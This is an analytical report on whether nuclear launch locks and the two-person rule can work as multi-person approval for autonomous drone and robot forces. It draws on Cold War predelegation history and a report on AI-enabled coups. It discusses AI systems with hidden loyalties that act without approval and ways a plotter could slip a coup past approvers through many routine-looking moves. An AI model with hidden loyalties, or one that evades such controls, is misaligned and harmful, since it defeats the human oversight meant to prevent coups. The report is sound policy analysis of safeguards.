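# Why nuclear launch locks transfer poorly to autonomous forces that operate continuously

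## How nuclear launch locks work and why they are proposed for autonomous forces

Use control is the set of devices and procedures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use. In the United States it includes coded locks, rules against working on a weapon alone, and a chain of coded messages from the president to the crews who would launch. American officials developed these controls over decades, largely by trial and error, to govern an act that no country has carried out in war since 1945.

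Some researchers now want a related safeguard for robots and drones that work without a human operator. They expect armies to field these machines, and they fear that whoever commands enough of them could overthrow a government. Part of their remedy is to make the machines' orders depend on several people. This looks like the nuclear arrangement, but how similar it is depends on what nuclear safeguards do in practice, which is less than films suggest.

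### What the lock blocks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. A weapon must go through several stages before it can detonate, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), the directive that sets American surety policy, distinguishes two of them. Pre-arming sets the weapon up so that arming, launch or release will start the sequence that ends in a detonation. Arming readies it so that a signal from the fuze will work the firing system. The PAL acts before both stages, keeping the pre-arming circuits disabled until someone enters the code, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter from an older safety manual.

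Long-range missiles and bombers have their own coded controls. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020* (2020), an unofficial guide to the American arsenal, explains that their crews cannot launch without a code, which they receive from outside once the president has authorized use. A crew that wanted to start a war by itself would therefore have the missile but not the code, and a thief who stole a locked bomb would also lack the code. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that submarine crews kept some technical ability to launch after losing contact with their commanders until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to their missiles.

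Official documents make limited claims about these locks. The 1996 manual says that a PAL will "delay" a deliberate unauthorized act. The 2013 directive defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, without guaranteeing that it will never happen. A lock gives guards time to act, and their instructions are to keep intruders away from the weapon and, if that fails, to recover it immediately. Some weapons have further devices, such as one that destroys critical parts when it senses tampering, but the Department of Defense handbook states that no single set of features is on every weapon.

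Insiders call the aim the always/never rule, meaning that the weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. For accidents, "never" means that before the proper signals arrive, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million for each credible accident. These figures cover fires, lightning and plane crashes, but they don't measure what a determined person with access could do.

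Modern warheads also contain two independent electrical switches that isolate the firing circuits. One closes only when it receives a unique pattern of pulses that represents human intent. Designers may not store that pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The other closes only when the warhead follows its expected flight path. Neither switch tests whether the target is lawful or the war is sane. The PAL doesn't either, because the same code works for a justified order and a criminal one.

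### Two people below, one person above

The second safeguard is a procedure called the two-person rule, which bars anyone from reaching or operating a critical item alone. The current American version requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Both must have passed a reliability screening and know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Areas where the rule applies are called "no-lone zones". Sometimes the physical layout enforces the rule. In Titan II missile silos, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

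Knight-Boyle uses official documents, published accounts and interviews with former officials to reconstruct how these safeguards would work together in a launch. A president who decided to launch would contact a command centre, most likely the one in the Pentagon, and prove his identity with a code printed on a card nicknamed the biscuit. The card doesn't unlock any weapons, although people often mistake it for "the nuclear codes". Officers at the command centre would then write an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. They could send it within a minute.

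Launch crews open a safe, compare the message with a sealed card and unlock the missiles. At the set time, the two officers in each crew turn their keys together. For land-based missiles, each crew's key turn counts as a vote. Five crews serve each squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough to launch. One rogue crew therefore cannot fire the missiles, but two crews can carry out a genuine order even if the other three refuse. This means that launching takes fewer crews than blocking a launch. The missiles could leave perhaps two minutes after the order arrived, and nobody could recall them.

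The two-person rule governs how people carry out an order, not the decision to give one. The American president has sole authority to use nuclear weapons, a policy that the National Security Council wrote down in 1948 and the Pentagon reaffirmed in 2024. He needs nobody's consent and has no legal duty to consult anyone. For a time in the Cold War, presidents gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency, but they later withdrew it. According to Knight-Boyle, Harry Truman took control of the bomb partly to keep it from a trigger-happy general. The later locks and codes protect the same civilian monopoly against everyone below the president.

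That leaves people as the only check on a bad order from the top. Military officers must refuse an illegal order, and General Robert Kehler, who once headed the command responsible for American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that the officers who take the president's call would ask questions and bring in others. A crew in a bunker has no chance to do this, because it sees an authentic message and knows nothing of the reasons behind it. Senior officials have twice tried to add an informal check, though neither man had the legal power to stop a launch order. In 1974 the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to check any launch order with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. Around the time of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, asked to be told of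 any nuclear order from Donald Trump.

Knight-Boyle considers requiring a second person to approve the president's launch order and thinks it would fail. A veto for an unelected official would probably not survive a constitutional challenge, and a defense secretary is a poor check on the president who appointed him. If the second person were dead, unreachable or unwilling to agree, the country might be unable to answer an attack, when the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. Knight-Boyle concedes that sole authority may be the best arrangement available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and treats this as an argument for getting rid of the weapons. In May 2026, during the war in Iran, Slovic and McDermott argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the president's psychology had raised the risk of nuclear use and that the people around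 him should act on it.

### Forces that act under standing orders

A launch order is a discrete authorization, which permits one identifiable act and ends when that act is done. Most military and police work relies on standing authorizations, which permit a class of acts in advance and remain valid until they expire or someone withdraws them. For example, a sentry doesn't need a new order for each person he stops at the gate.

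In this report, an autonomous force is a group of armed or policing machines that carry out tasks over time and choose their own actions within given limits. For example, an officer might instruct a fleet of drones to patrol a border strip for a month and stop any vehicle that crosses. The officer approves this type of stop in advance but does not approve each one, and may never hear about most of them.

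Such forces raise fears of coups. In a coup, soldiers or other members of an elite seize power by force or the threat of it. By one standard count, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. In a self-coup, someone who already holds office unlawfully seizes more power, as when a president dissolves the legislature and rules without it.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI would make both much easier. They note that even dictators depend on other people, because somebody has to drive the tanks, and soldiers often refuse to help with a coup. In established democracies, coup attempts are rare because soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. If machines could fully replace soldiers and obeyed one person, that person would need no human supporters.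 The machines would not have to make up the whole army, since coups have succeeded with very small forces when the rest of the military stood aside. In 1967, for example, sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

Much depends on whether a military would ever buy machines that obey one person. Davidson and colleagues grant that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and that the public and the military will press for systems that follow the law. They worry more about confusion than about a plot. In one of their scenarios, a rival power is threatening, officials are in a hurry, and the head of state correctly points out that he is commander in chief. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which prevails when the two conflict. This is a forecast about systems well beyond those that existed in April 2025,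 and it relies on history for how people behave and on invented scenarios for how machines would. But it doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions when the military buys the robots, which makes it harder to dismiss than the usual picture of a robot army.

### The proposal

To counter this danger, Davidson and colleagues propose a rule that no single individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup. They sketch two ways to implement it but say they are unsure which specific rules would work best.

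One proposal is to keep the ordinary chain of command, with human officers in it. Each junior officer would command a small group of machines, and a general who wanted a thousand of them would have to go through the officers who control them. The general would again depend on other people, though on fewer of them than before automation. A colonel could refuse to pass on an order to surround parliament, even if his robots would obey it.

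The other is joint approval. Large groups of machines could act together, but an order to them would take effect only after several people approved it. A larger change in strategic objectives could require more approvers, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. Of the two, this is the version that resembles the nuclear two-person rule and raises the question of what the approvers would be approving.

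Shared control covers only part of the danger. Davidson and colleagues describe four routes to a coup with military AI: a leader whom the machines openly obey, a hidden loyalty built into them, a hacker who takes them over, and a private force built in secret. They propose shared control over orders for the first route. Robots with a hidden loyalty would act without approval, and a hacker would bypass the approvers. For those cases, Davidson and colleagues recommend other measures, including several independent suppliers of military AI and stronger computer security.

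The proponents also face the objection that a leader strong enough to attempt a coup is strong enough to abolish the rule first. They accept that this could happen, but reply that many would-be usurpers may be opportunists, so removing the easy chance could prevent most attempts. They add that a leader may be unable to abolish an established safeguard alone, because other powerful people would lose by the change and could join forces to resist it. These replies seem right about opportunists but are less reassuring about a president who has a loyal majority in the legislature and several years to act.

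### Why the nuclear precedent appeals

Davidson and colleagues argue for joint approval because concentrated command is dangerous, and they do not rely on nuclear practice. Still, the proposal is likely to remind people of two officers with two keys, and the comparison is appealing.

The most obvious reason to propose nuclear launch controls for autonomous forces is that they already exist and have worked. Knight-Boyle, who does not favor sole presidential authority, judges the chance of a launch without a presidential order to be extremely low. A state has put its most destructive weapons under the control of codes and paired officers while still keeping them ready to fire within minutes. Generals who object that shared control would cripple autonomous forces therefore have to explain why their case is different.

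Locks also work without anyone having to judge a crew's intentions. A PAL stops a disloyal crew and a confused one equally well. This advantage matters more with AI, where tests might never reveal a hidden loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. The nuclear arsenal has a similar feature, a command that lets a person disable a warhead's essential parts without an explosion. But a weapon with a PAL stays inert until the code arrives, whereas a robot with an off-switch keeps operating until somebody uses it.

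Joint approval would also leave hard judgments, such as whether an order is legal, to people. Davidson and colleagues expect commanders to distrust the alternative, which is to build machines that decide for themselves when an order is illegal and refuse it. With several human approvers, the machine would only need to check that the approvals are genuine, much as a launch crew compares a message with the card in its safe.

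Nuclear safeguards protect the president's decision from subordinates, thieves and accidents, but in a self-coup the danger is the president. Davidson and colleagues are asking for the president's orders to need approval from someone else, which the United States has never required for a nuclear launch. Some of Knight-Boyle's objections to requiring such approval are weaker for autonomous forces. A decision to send robots into the capital has no ten-minute deadline, so an approver who is hard to reach would be inconvenient but not catastrophic. The constitutional objection still applies, and so does the one about appointees, unless some of the approvers are judges or others whom the president cannot dismiss.

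Autonomous forces also make it harder to tell what counts as a new order. A missile crew receives a launch order as a short message containing a plan and a time. The border drones received their order weeks ago and are still acting on it. If their commander moves them to the roads around the capital, he may regard the move as the same patrol in a different place and never ask the approvers to sign anything.

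## One rare act versus continuous operation: the argument premise by premise

A missile crew knows when it is being asked to launch. The commander of the border drones may go a whole month without reaching a moment that obviously calls for a second signature. The case against copying launch locks for autonomous forces starts from this difference:

1. A multi-person lock works when the locked act is rare, so that the people who hold the keys seldom have to turn them.
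2. The act must be easy to identify, so that nobody can perform it while believing or pretending that it is something else.
3. It must be separable from everything else the force does, so that blocking it leaves the rest of the force working.
4. The rules must forbid it by default, so that nothing happens if nobody answers.
5. Refusing it must cost little in ordinary times, so that commanders have no daily reason to weaken the lock.
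6. The work of an autonomous force meets none of these conditions.
7. People must therefore approve that work either constantly, which costs too much, or broadly, which constrains too little.

A nuclear launch comes close to meeting all five conditions. It is extremely rare, a crew cannot mistake it for routine work, and it cannot happen without codes from outside. Not launching does no harm on an ordinary day but might do great harm in a crisis, which is why the fifth condition covers only ordinary times.

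The sixth premise is a claim of fact, and it is truer of some forces than of others.

### Three forces to test

Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and incoming missiles. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American policy group ARI, lists it with the Navy's Aegis and Phalanx among systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. The American military defines an autonomous weapon as any system that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator (quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026), so one activation covers every later shot.

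During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado that they had classified as a radar-seeking missile and an American F/A-18 that they had classified as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. CNAS (2017), a think tank that published the Army psychologist John Hawley's study of Patriot, attributes the shootdowns to both human and machine failures. *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* (Hawley, 2008) puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which implies only about eleven engagements during the invasion.

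The armed border drone is closest to the force that scholars of coups fear. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that an AI weapon patrolling a border could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. Their list of military AI systems includes a border defence robot that the Indian Army has demonstrated.

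Police drones are already in daily use, and Chula Vista, a city south of San Diego, has the oldest American programme for sending them to emergency calls. An officer in the operations centre listens to 911 calls as they come in and can launch a drone before anyone dispatches a patrol car. According to the Chula Vista Police Department (2026), the programme passed 25,000 missions on 8 May 2026, in a little under eight years. Drones reached the scene before patrol officers 17,170 times, and in those cases took 97 seconds on average. They played a role in 4,138 arrests and made a patrol visit unnecessary 4,629 times. The department says that it does not use them for general patrol or surveillance. The programme is small, with about seven drones built for this work and two full-time pilots, one for weekdays and one for weekends (UAS Vision, *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, 2026).

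Other cities are adopting the idea. San Francisco's police make more than 600 drone flights a month (Melendez and Myers, 2026, *A look at SFPD's new drone program*). Los Angeles sent out drones more than 3,500 times in 2025, according to *Drones Take on Bigger Role as LAPD Looks Beyond Helicopters*. In Chula Vista, a person flies most missions, but Tucson is starting a one-year trial of autonomous drones. The city expects them to reach fires, serious crashes and water rescues within two to three minutes (Cree, 2026, *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls*).

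### How rare, and how recognizable?

Chula Vista's programme went from 20,000 missions to 25,000 between July 2024 and May 2026. That is seven or eight a day, few enough that an officer routinely authorizes each one. Patriot's eleven or so engagements were also few enough for people to have approved one by one, if they had had the time. So a force can operate continuously and still perform few of the acts that matter most.

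The border fleet is different because its routine work is using power over people. Each time a drone follows a vehicle, blocks its way or lets it pass, it makes a choice that an approver might reasonably want to see. Chula Vista could end up in the same position without buying weapons. It already has a docked drone that can launch, navigate and return on its own. If the department let such drones answer every call of a certain type, the caller would trigger the flight, and a standing authorization would replace the officer's decision about each one.

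A launch in Chula Vista is also easy to identify, and each flight goes into a public log with a map and a short explanation. But approving the launch does not determine what the camera films on the way, so the department has a further rule telling operators not to point the camera downward until the drone is over the scene. Even when each launch is approved separately, the approval covers only part of what the drone does, and a standing rule has to cover the rest.

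With the border fleet, there may be no recognizable act at all. Burak Oktenli, who researches authority over autonomous systems, described the problem in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An autonomous operation consists of small steps, such as moving or scanning, that each look permissible. The harm comes from the sequence, so a control that checks one step at a time will miss it. Oktenli was writing about combat and cyberattacks, but the point applies even more to a coup, where loyal troops also take the same kinds of steps. Knowing the weapon type doesn't help the approver much either. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the same loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, may switch between human-approved and AI-run strikes during a mission.

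### What happens when nobody answers

A Patriot battery can track aircraft without firing at them, so its dangerous act can be separated from its other work. A police drone's flight can likewise be separated from any arrest that follows, because officers make the arrest. A border drone's routine work can't be separated from its dangerous act. When an armed machine parks across a road and a driver turns back, the machine has already done its job, so there is no later step to lock.

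The default also differs, since a police drone stays on the roof until someone sends it, while a border drone with a month's orders keeps going until someone stops it. Some air-defence systems let an operator override them but need no further input to fire, so an operator who does nothing has in effect agreed. Oktenli objects that any action the machine finishes before a person can react was taken without authority, even if the manual calls the system supervised.

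The premise that refusal does little harm fails most clearly for Patriot. If an approver hesitates over a real incoming missile, the missile hits, and people at the target are harmed on an ordinary day of war. The harm in Chula Vista would be milder. Two approvers who each took a minute, one after the other, would add 120 seconds to a response that now averages 97. The drone would often arrive no earlier than a patrol car, and the city would have little reason to keep it. On the border, any single refusal does little harm, since one more vehicle gets across, but refusing by default would mean having no border patrol.

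The sixth premise is therefore too broad. It fits the border fleet well, the battery only on default and cost, and today's police drones hardly at all. The argument applies to a force when a large number of its machines choose for themselves among many small uses of power.

### The arithmetic of grain

An approval's grain is how much activity it covers, from a single act (fine) to a whole operation (coarse). The trade-off is easiest to see with invented numbers.

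Suppose that 500 drones each make 20 consequential decisions a day, or 10,000 in all. If two people must approve each decision and each spends one minute on it, approvals take about 333 person-hours a day, enough to fully occupy 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If the approvers instead sign one order a day for each group of ten drones, they sign 50 orders, and each order covers 200 decisions.

| One approval covers | Approvals a day | Approvers' time a day | Decisions per approval | What gets through |
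|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 10,000 | 333 hours | 1 | A series of moves that each look routine |
| One drone for a day | 500 | 17 hours | 20 | Drones that have separate approvals and converge on one place |
| Ten drones for a day | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 200 | Anything a group does under a loosely worded order |
| The whole fleet for a day | 1 | 2 minutes | 10,000 | A change of purpose after the morning's signature |

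The top row follows the nuclear analogy, but besides being burdensome, it can miss a dangerous deployment made up of harmless moves. Suppose a commander wants sixty drones around the legislature by evening. The approvers receive requests to move one drone to a junction, another to a bridge and a third to a car park, scattered among thousands of similar requests from the rest of the fleet. Each request is harmless by itself, and after a few hundred of them most people stop checking. The commander might get all sixty moves approved by two people.

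Approving orders for whole groups instead of single decisions can make the same plan easier to spot. With 50 orders a day, two approvers could each spend an hour on every order, for a total of 100 person-hours, less than a third of the time needed to approve single decisions. An approver who reads six orders side by side can see that all six groups are going to the government district, which no single move would reveal. However, drones and soldiers are not equivalent, but if sixty machines could do what sixty troops did in Dahomey, a plotter would need only six bad approvals out of fifty.

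At this level of detail, the approvers can't see how the drones will carry out the order. An instruction to keep the roads around the legislature clear covers both clearing a path for an ambulance and turning back the legislators' cars. The drones would choose between these readings about 200 times per group, and the approvers would find out only afterwards, if at all. Military orders can be much broader. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* gives the example of an instruction to identify and destroy targets within a defined area, meant for intense fighting where no civilians are present.

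Limiting how much each approval can release can make coarse approvals safer. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists multi-party authorization, a cap on the autonomous force that any one person commands, and geofencing to keep machines out of set areas. With a cap of ten drones, the plotter in the example would need five accomplices as well as the approvers' signatures. A cap has a considerable advantage over a signature because it doesn't depend on anyone reading an order carefully.

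The invented numbers also make approving everything look more feasible than it is. The Cipher Brief's *America Is Buying an Army It Cannot Command* reports an American plan to buy 340,000 cheap expendable systems by 2027 and a target of a million drones by 2028. If a tenth of the 340,000 operated on a given day and each made 20 such decisions, having two people approve each decision would require about 2,800 people working eight-hour shifts.

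But the result depends heavily on which decisions count as consequential. If only one decision in a hundred warranted approval, the 500 drones would produce 100 requests a day, and two approvers could handle them in under two hours. The seventh premise does not account for the fact that approval can be both infrequent and specific if it is required only for a small class of acts that matter, for which killing is the obvious candidate.

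### Locking only the shot

Nuclear forces also operate continuously. Submarines patrol for months, missile crews are on duty around the clock, and guards with standing orders protect the weapons. The lock covers only the final step, and everything before it happens under standing authorizations. A submarine can change course, for example, without two officers approving it. If that is the model, a launch should be compared with a robot's shot rather than with everything the robot does in a day.

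This objection seriously weakens the argument. A shot from a border robot would be rare in peacetime. It is easy to identify because an electrical circuit has to fire the gun, and engineers can separate that circuit from the wheels and cameras. The gun can stay disabled by default, which would have no drawback on most days. All five conditions therefore hold. Several people have proposed locks of roughly this kind, though they differ considerably on who should hold the key.

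*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper for the robot arms control group ICRAC, leaves the decision to fire with people. It proposes a way to check compliance with a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. An accountable operator and an accountable commander would carry physical keys that encode their identities, and the weapon would not work without those keys. The operator would take one unmistakable action to select an ambiguous target and another to fire. The console would save the video and commands from just before the shot. A sealed device would then store the time and a hash, a short code computed from the saved record that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. A second device on the weapon would log the moment of firing, so that inspectors could later confirm that a human command came first.

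The scheme is less like the two-person rule than its two keys suggest. Gubrud and Altmann allow the operator and the commander to be the same person, and most of the scheme's mechanisms provide evidence after a shot instead of preventing one. They also concede that inspectors could hardly verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and that turning one on might be as simple as flipping a software switch. Their proposal would help a court establish who fired on a crowd, but that might not deter a usurper who expected to control the courts.

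Musandu (2014), an independent researcher, designed a protocol that lets an autonomous weapon attack only after a "codified key" has triggered the right rule. This works quite differently from a permissive action link, because no person holds the key. The weapon generates a new one whenever its sensors detect a target, combining segments that include its own identity number, the time, the target's features, and labels such as hostile or neutral. The key then triggers one of 14 switching rules. One permits a preprogrammed attack, one forbids attack, one invites a human operator to carry it out, and one disarms the weapon if it breaks down or non-combatants capture it. If a key triggers two rules at once, the weapon cancels both and waits for the next key.

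In the terms used for nuclear weapons, this is a standing authorization. The owner sets the thresholds before the mission, and the machine decides whether a target meets them. The key's reliability depends on the sensors, so a system that misread a friendly jet as a missile, as Patriot did, would issue itself a valid key to shoot the jet down. The protocol offers even less protection against a coup, because the owner's own ethics and worldview are among the settings. Musandu acknowledges that an autonomous weapon can only be as ethical as its owner. The aim was to make weapons obey the laws of war, and checking the target makes sense for that purpose. Musandu's *Post-Westgate SWAT* (2014) also predicts that faster robots will erode human approval of each shot.

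In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a newer design that puts several officers back into the process. A military could require their joint approval for chosen classes of engagement. Each designated officer would have a separately run program that tests a proposed shot against rules written in advance. If the shot passes, the program releases its share of a digital credential, and the weapon can fire once enough shares are combined. Hacking one program would not be enough. The design avoids the staffing problem because software answers at machine speed, but the officers no longer decide on each shot. Instead, a computer combines standing authorizations they have already given. A plotter would need shots that satisfied every officer's rules. That is a real obstacle, but rules written for a border war might well allow fire at armed men near a public building,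 including the guards of the legislature.

Oktenli would require a live person's approval for the gravest acts, with the check outside the AI model, ideally in hardware, so that nobody could persuade the model to bypass it. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if approval did not come. Low-stakes and reversible actions would go ahead without approval. This is probably the closest equivalent of a launch lock for robots, since a missing reply blocks the action and the approver sees only a few requests. It would stop the border machine that mistakes warning shots for an attack, and it would stop a junior commander who decided to open fire on his own.

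A lock on firing does less against a coup, because many coups succeed without a shot. Oktenli's examples of low-stakes actions include repositioning, which is what troops do when they surround a parliament. A wider lock that also covered blocking roads and detaining people would catch more, but the border force does both every day, so the approvers would again face thousands of requests.

Waiting for human approval can be too slow for a different set of weapons, defences against incoming missiles and shells. Gubrud and Altmann exempt these when people cannot react in time, provided that a person supervises and the system waits for a human decision whenever waiting is safe. They allow no exemption for firing at people. The exemption seems to add little risk of a coup, because a Patriot battery cannot be used to arrest a cabinet. Whoever controls the battery could, however, threaten any aircraft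 the government tried to use.

A lock on each drone may also be in the wrong place. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that autonomy now lies less in the drone than in the software that fuses sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike. Small Wars Journal (2026), discussing their argument, describes software that already assigns targets and sequences fire across hundreds of platforms. If each drone needed two human approvals but one program chose all the targets and drafted all the requests, the approvers would be judging that program's account of the battlefield, and whoever controlled the program would control most of what they saw.

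War strains the firing lock most, because it removes the ordinary times on which the fifth condition depends. An army fighting with thousands of drones while the enemy jams its radio links could not wait for two signatures per shot. Its commanders would ask for the locks to be opened in advance for a whole campaign, and the request would be hard to refuse. Some American nuclear commanders held this kind of advance permission during the Cold War. Once the locks were open, they would not stop a general from turning the same drones on his own capital.

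## Advance permission to use nuclear weapons: when the lock became a standing order

The comparison between launch locks and autonomous forces assumes that each use of nuclear weapons needs its own authorization, which was only partly true for much of the Cold War. From 1956, American presidents also gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice called predelegation. Like the border drones' patrol order, this was a standing authorization, and it took effect whenever a commander judged that its conditions were met.

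Predelegation was consistent with the president's sole authority because, as Wellerstein (2019) points out in *NC3 Decision Making*, it presumes that someone higher up held the authority first and then passed it down. But it forced presidents and their staffs to write down in advance who could act, in response to what, and for how long. Anyone who writes standing orders for armed machines must specify the same things.

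### Permission to shoot down bombers

Air defence forces were the first to get advance permission to use nuclear weapons, because an attack would leave no time to ask for it. In 1954 Dwight Eisenhower appointed a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of MIT, to study the danger of surprise attack. In February 1955 the panel recommended that American air defences rely mainly on nuclear warheads and that the military receive authority in advance to fire them at once. It expected little harm to people on the ground, since the warheads were fairly weak and would explode high up. It estimated that firing all of them would release about as much energy as one strategic bomb.

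*NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*, a policy paper of March 1956 reproduced by Wellerstein (2020), left the president to decide what permission to give in advance. Eisenhower signed the air-defence authorization the next month. The permission soon covered a large stock of weapons. The National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that gets secret records declassified, reports in its collection *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) that air-defence warheads made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961.

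General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, described the permission to a magazine in 1957. He said he could use any weapon he had against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody", although he would probably be on the phone to people when it went off. When a newspaper picked up the story a year later, the Pentagon asked why he had kept discussing the subject after being ordered to stop. Partridge replied that he had disregarded the order because its wording did not make clear that it applied to his command. Little harm came of this, but the same officer would have had to interpret the conditions for firing a nuclear weapon.

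### The instructions of 1959

Eisenhower next extended advance permission to other kinds of attack. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarizes a draft of February 1957 that would have let commanders respond to an attack almost anywhere if they could not get a presidential decision in time. Commanders were to leave minor attacks alone, use no more weapons than necessary, strike only military targets and report to the president immediately. The memorandum *Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smith and Bowie, 15 May 1957) advised the secretary of state to accept advance permission for Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers, in case a nuclear attack cut it off from the president. Eisenhower approved general guidelines that month, but officials needed more than two years to turn them into orders.

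According to Burr's (2001) *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and a few others received advance permission. Eisenhower expected only six or seven top commanders to read the orders, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

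Several kinds of attack could trigger the permission: a submarine missile attack on the United States, an air attack on a major American force, a major assault on foreign territory where such a force was stationed, and a nuclear attack on the United States. Only attacks by Soviet or Chinese forces or their allies counted, and "minor" incidents did not. According to the National Security Archive (2001), an attack on forces abroad had to show an "evident intention" of making them militarily ineffective.

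The instructions did not clearly distinguish conventional from nuclear attack. Burr notes that if Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and ordinary artillery, the American commander in Europe could have started the nuclear war himself. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it fitted NATO's plans, which called for early use of nuclear weapons in a major European battle. Permission depended on the size of the danger, so a general who was losing would have had to judge whether his losses were "major" enough.

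Strategic Air Command's advance permission lasted only until its commander could communicate with the president or a lawful substitute, according to orders that appear in part in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. He also had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The Atlantic commander could act only in cases of "grave necessity" and had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them on the way to their targets.

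The *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, published by the Office of the Historian, required the commander to try every available means of communication to find out whether an attack had occurred. If he established that communication was impossible, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. Censors have removed much of the surrounding text, so he may have had other checks to make. Eisenhower had insisted that a commander must know in fact that a nuclear attack had taken place, and it is hard to see how a loss of communication alone could have met that standard.

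Eisenhower worked hard to narrow the wording. In June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he admitted that the need for speed might require more delegation. That December, according to the National Security Archive, he worried that the top commanders might pass the permission to subordinates, such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that the orders must not give commanders a licence to use the weapons. He wanted to approve any further guidance himself. After two years of redrafting, he evidently did not trust the text alone to make the orders clear, and he asked Gates to meet the commanders so that all of them understood the orders the same way.

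### Lost contact in the Pacific

Written orders did not settle who held the permission in practice. In 1959 and 1960 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, visited American command posts across the Pacific to study how they controlled nuclear weapons. Ellsberg (2009) recounts in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, had given his subordinates the same kind of advance permission for times when they lost contact with him. Eisenhower had wanted to control this practice.

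The communications link between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day on average, and so did the one between Hawaii and the western Pacific. An outage alone did not allow anyone to fire, because the permission was meant for a crisis. But it met one of the conditions, and an officer who was cut off had to judge the rest without being able to ask anyone.

In 1960, an American major at Kunsan in South Korea had twelve planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and believed that he could order them to attack targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg told this story at a press conference, which the newspaper report *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’* covered in 1977. The major's belief does not prove that he had this authority, and the account depends on Ellsberg's memory of their conversation. But declassified documents later confirmed what Ellsberg said about the top commanders. By 1968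 the Pentagon also had written rules for what Felt had arranged for himself, specifying who would take over a commander's "personal authority" if he was unavailable.

### From Kennedy to Furtherance

In January 1961 Ellsberg described the Pacific arrangements to McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's new national security adviser. Bundy warned Kennedy the same month that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy let the orders stand, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). They remained in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

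The missile crisis tested the air-defence permission. War plans for Florida allowed only conventional weapons, and General John Gerhart, who commanded North American air defence, asked whether this overrode his standing authority to use nuclear weapons against bombers from Cuba. He pointed out that most sites armed with the Nike-Hercules, the Army's main anti-aircraft missile, had no conventional warheads. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the defence of Florida would be non-nuclear unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. So the chiefs could narrow a standing permission within days, at least in one region. But the Army had armed its missile sites assuming the permission would hold, and the same order elsewhere would have left most sites with little to fire.

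The crisis may have influenced Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. In January 1963 he told other officials that advance permission was not in the American interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Fourteen months later he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of Eisenhower's advance permission. Johnson did so, on the understanding that it was "basically the same."

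Bundy (1964) summarized the orders for Johnson that September in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. The orders covered four emergencies, and the rules depended on what the weapons would hit.

| Emergency | Duty to contact the president first | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | None, if the delay would make the attack impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
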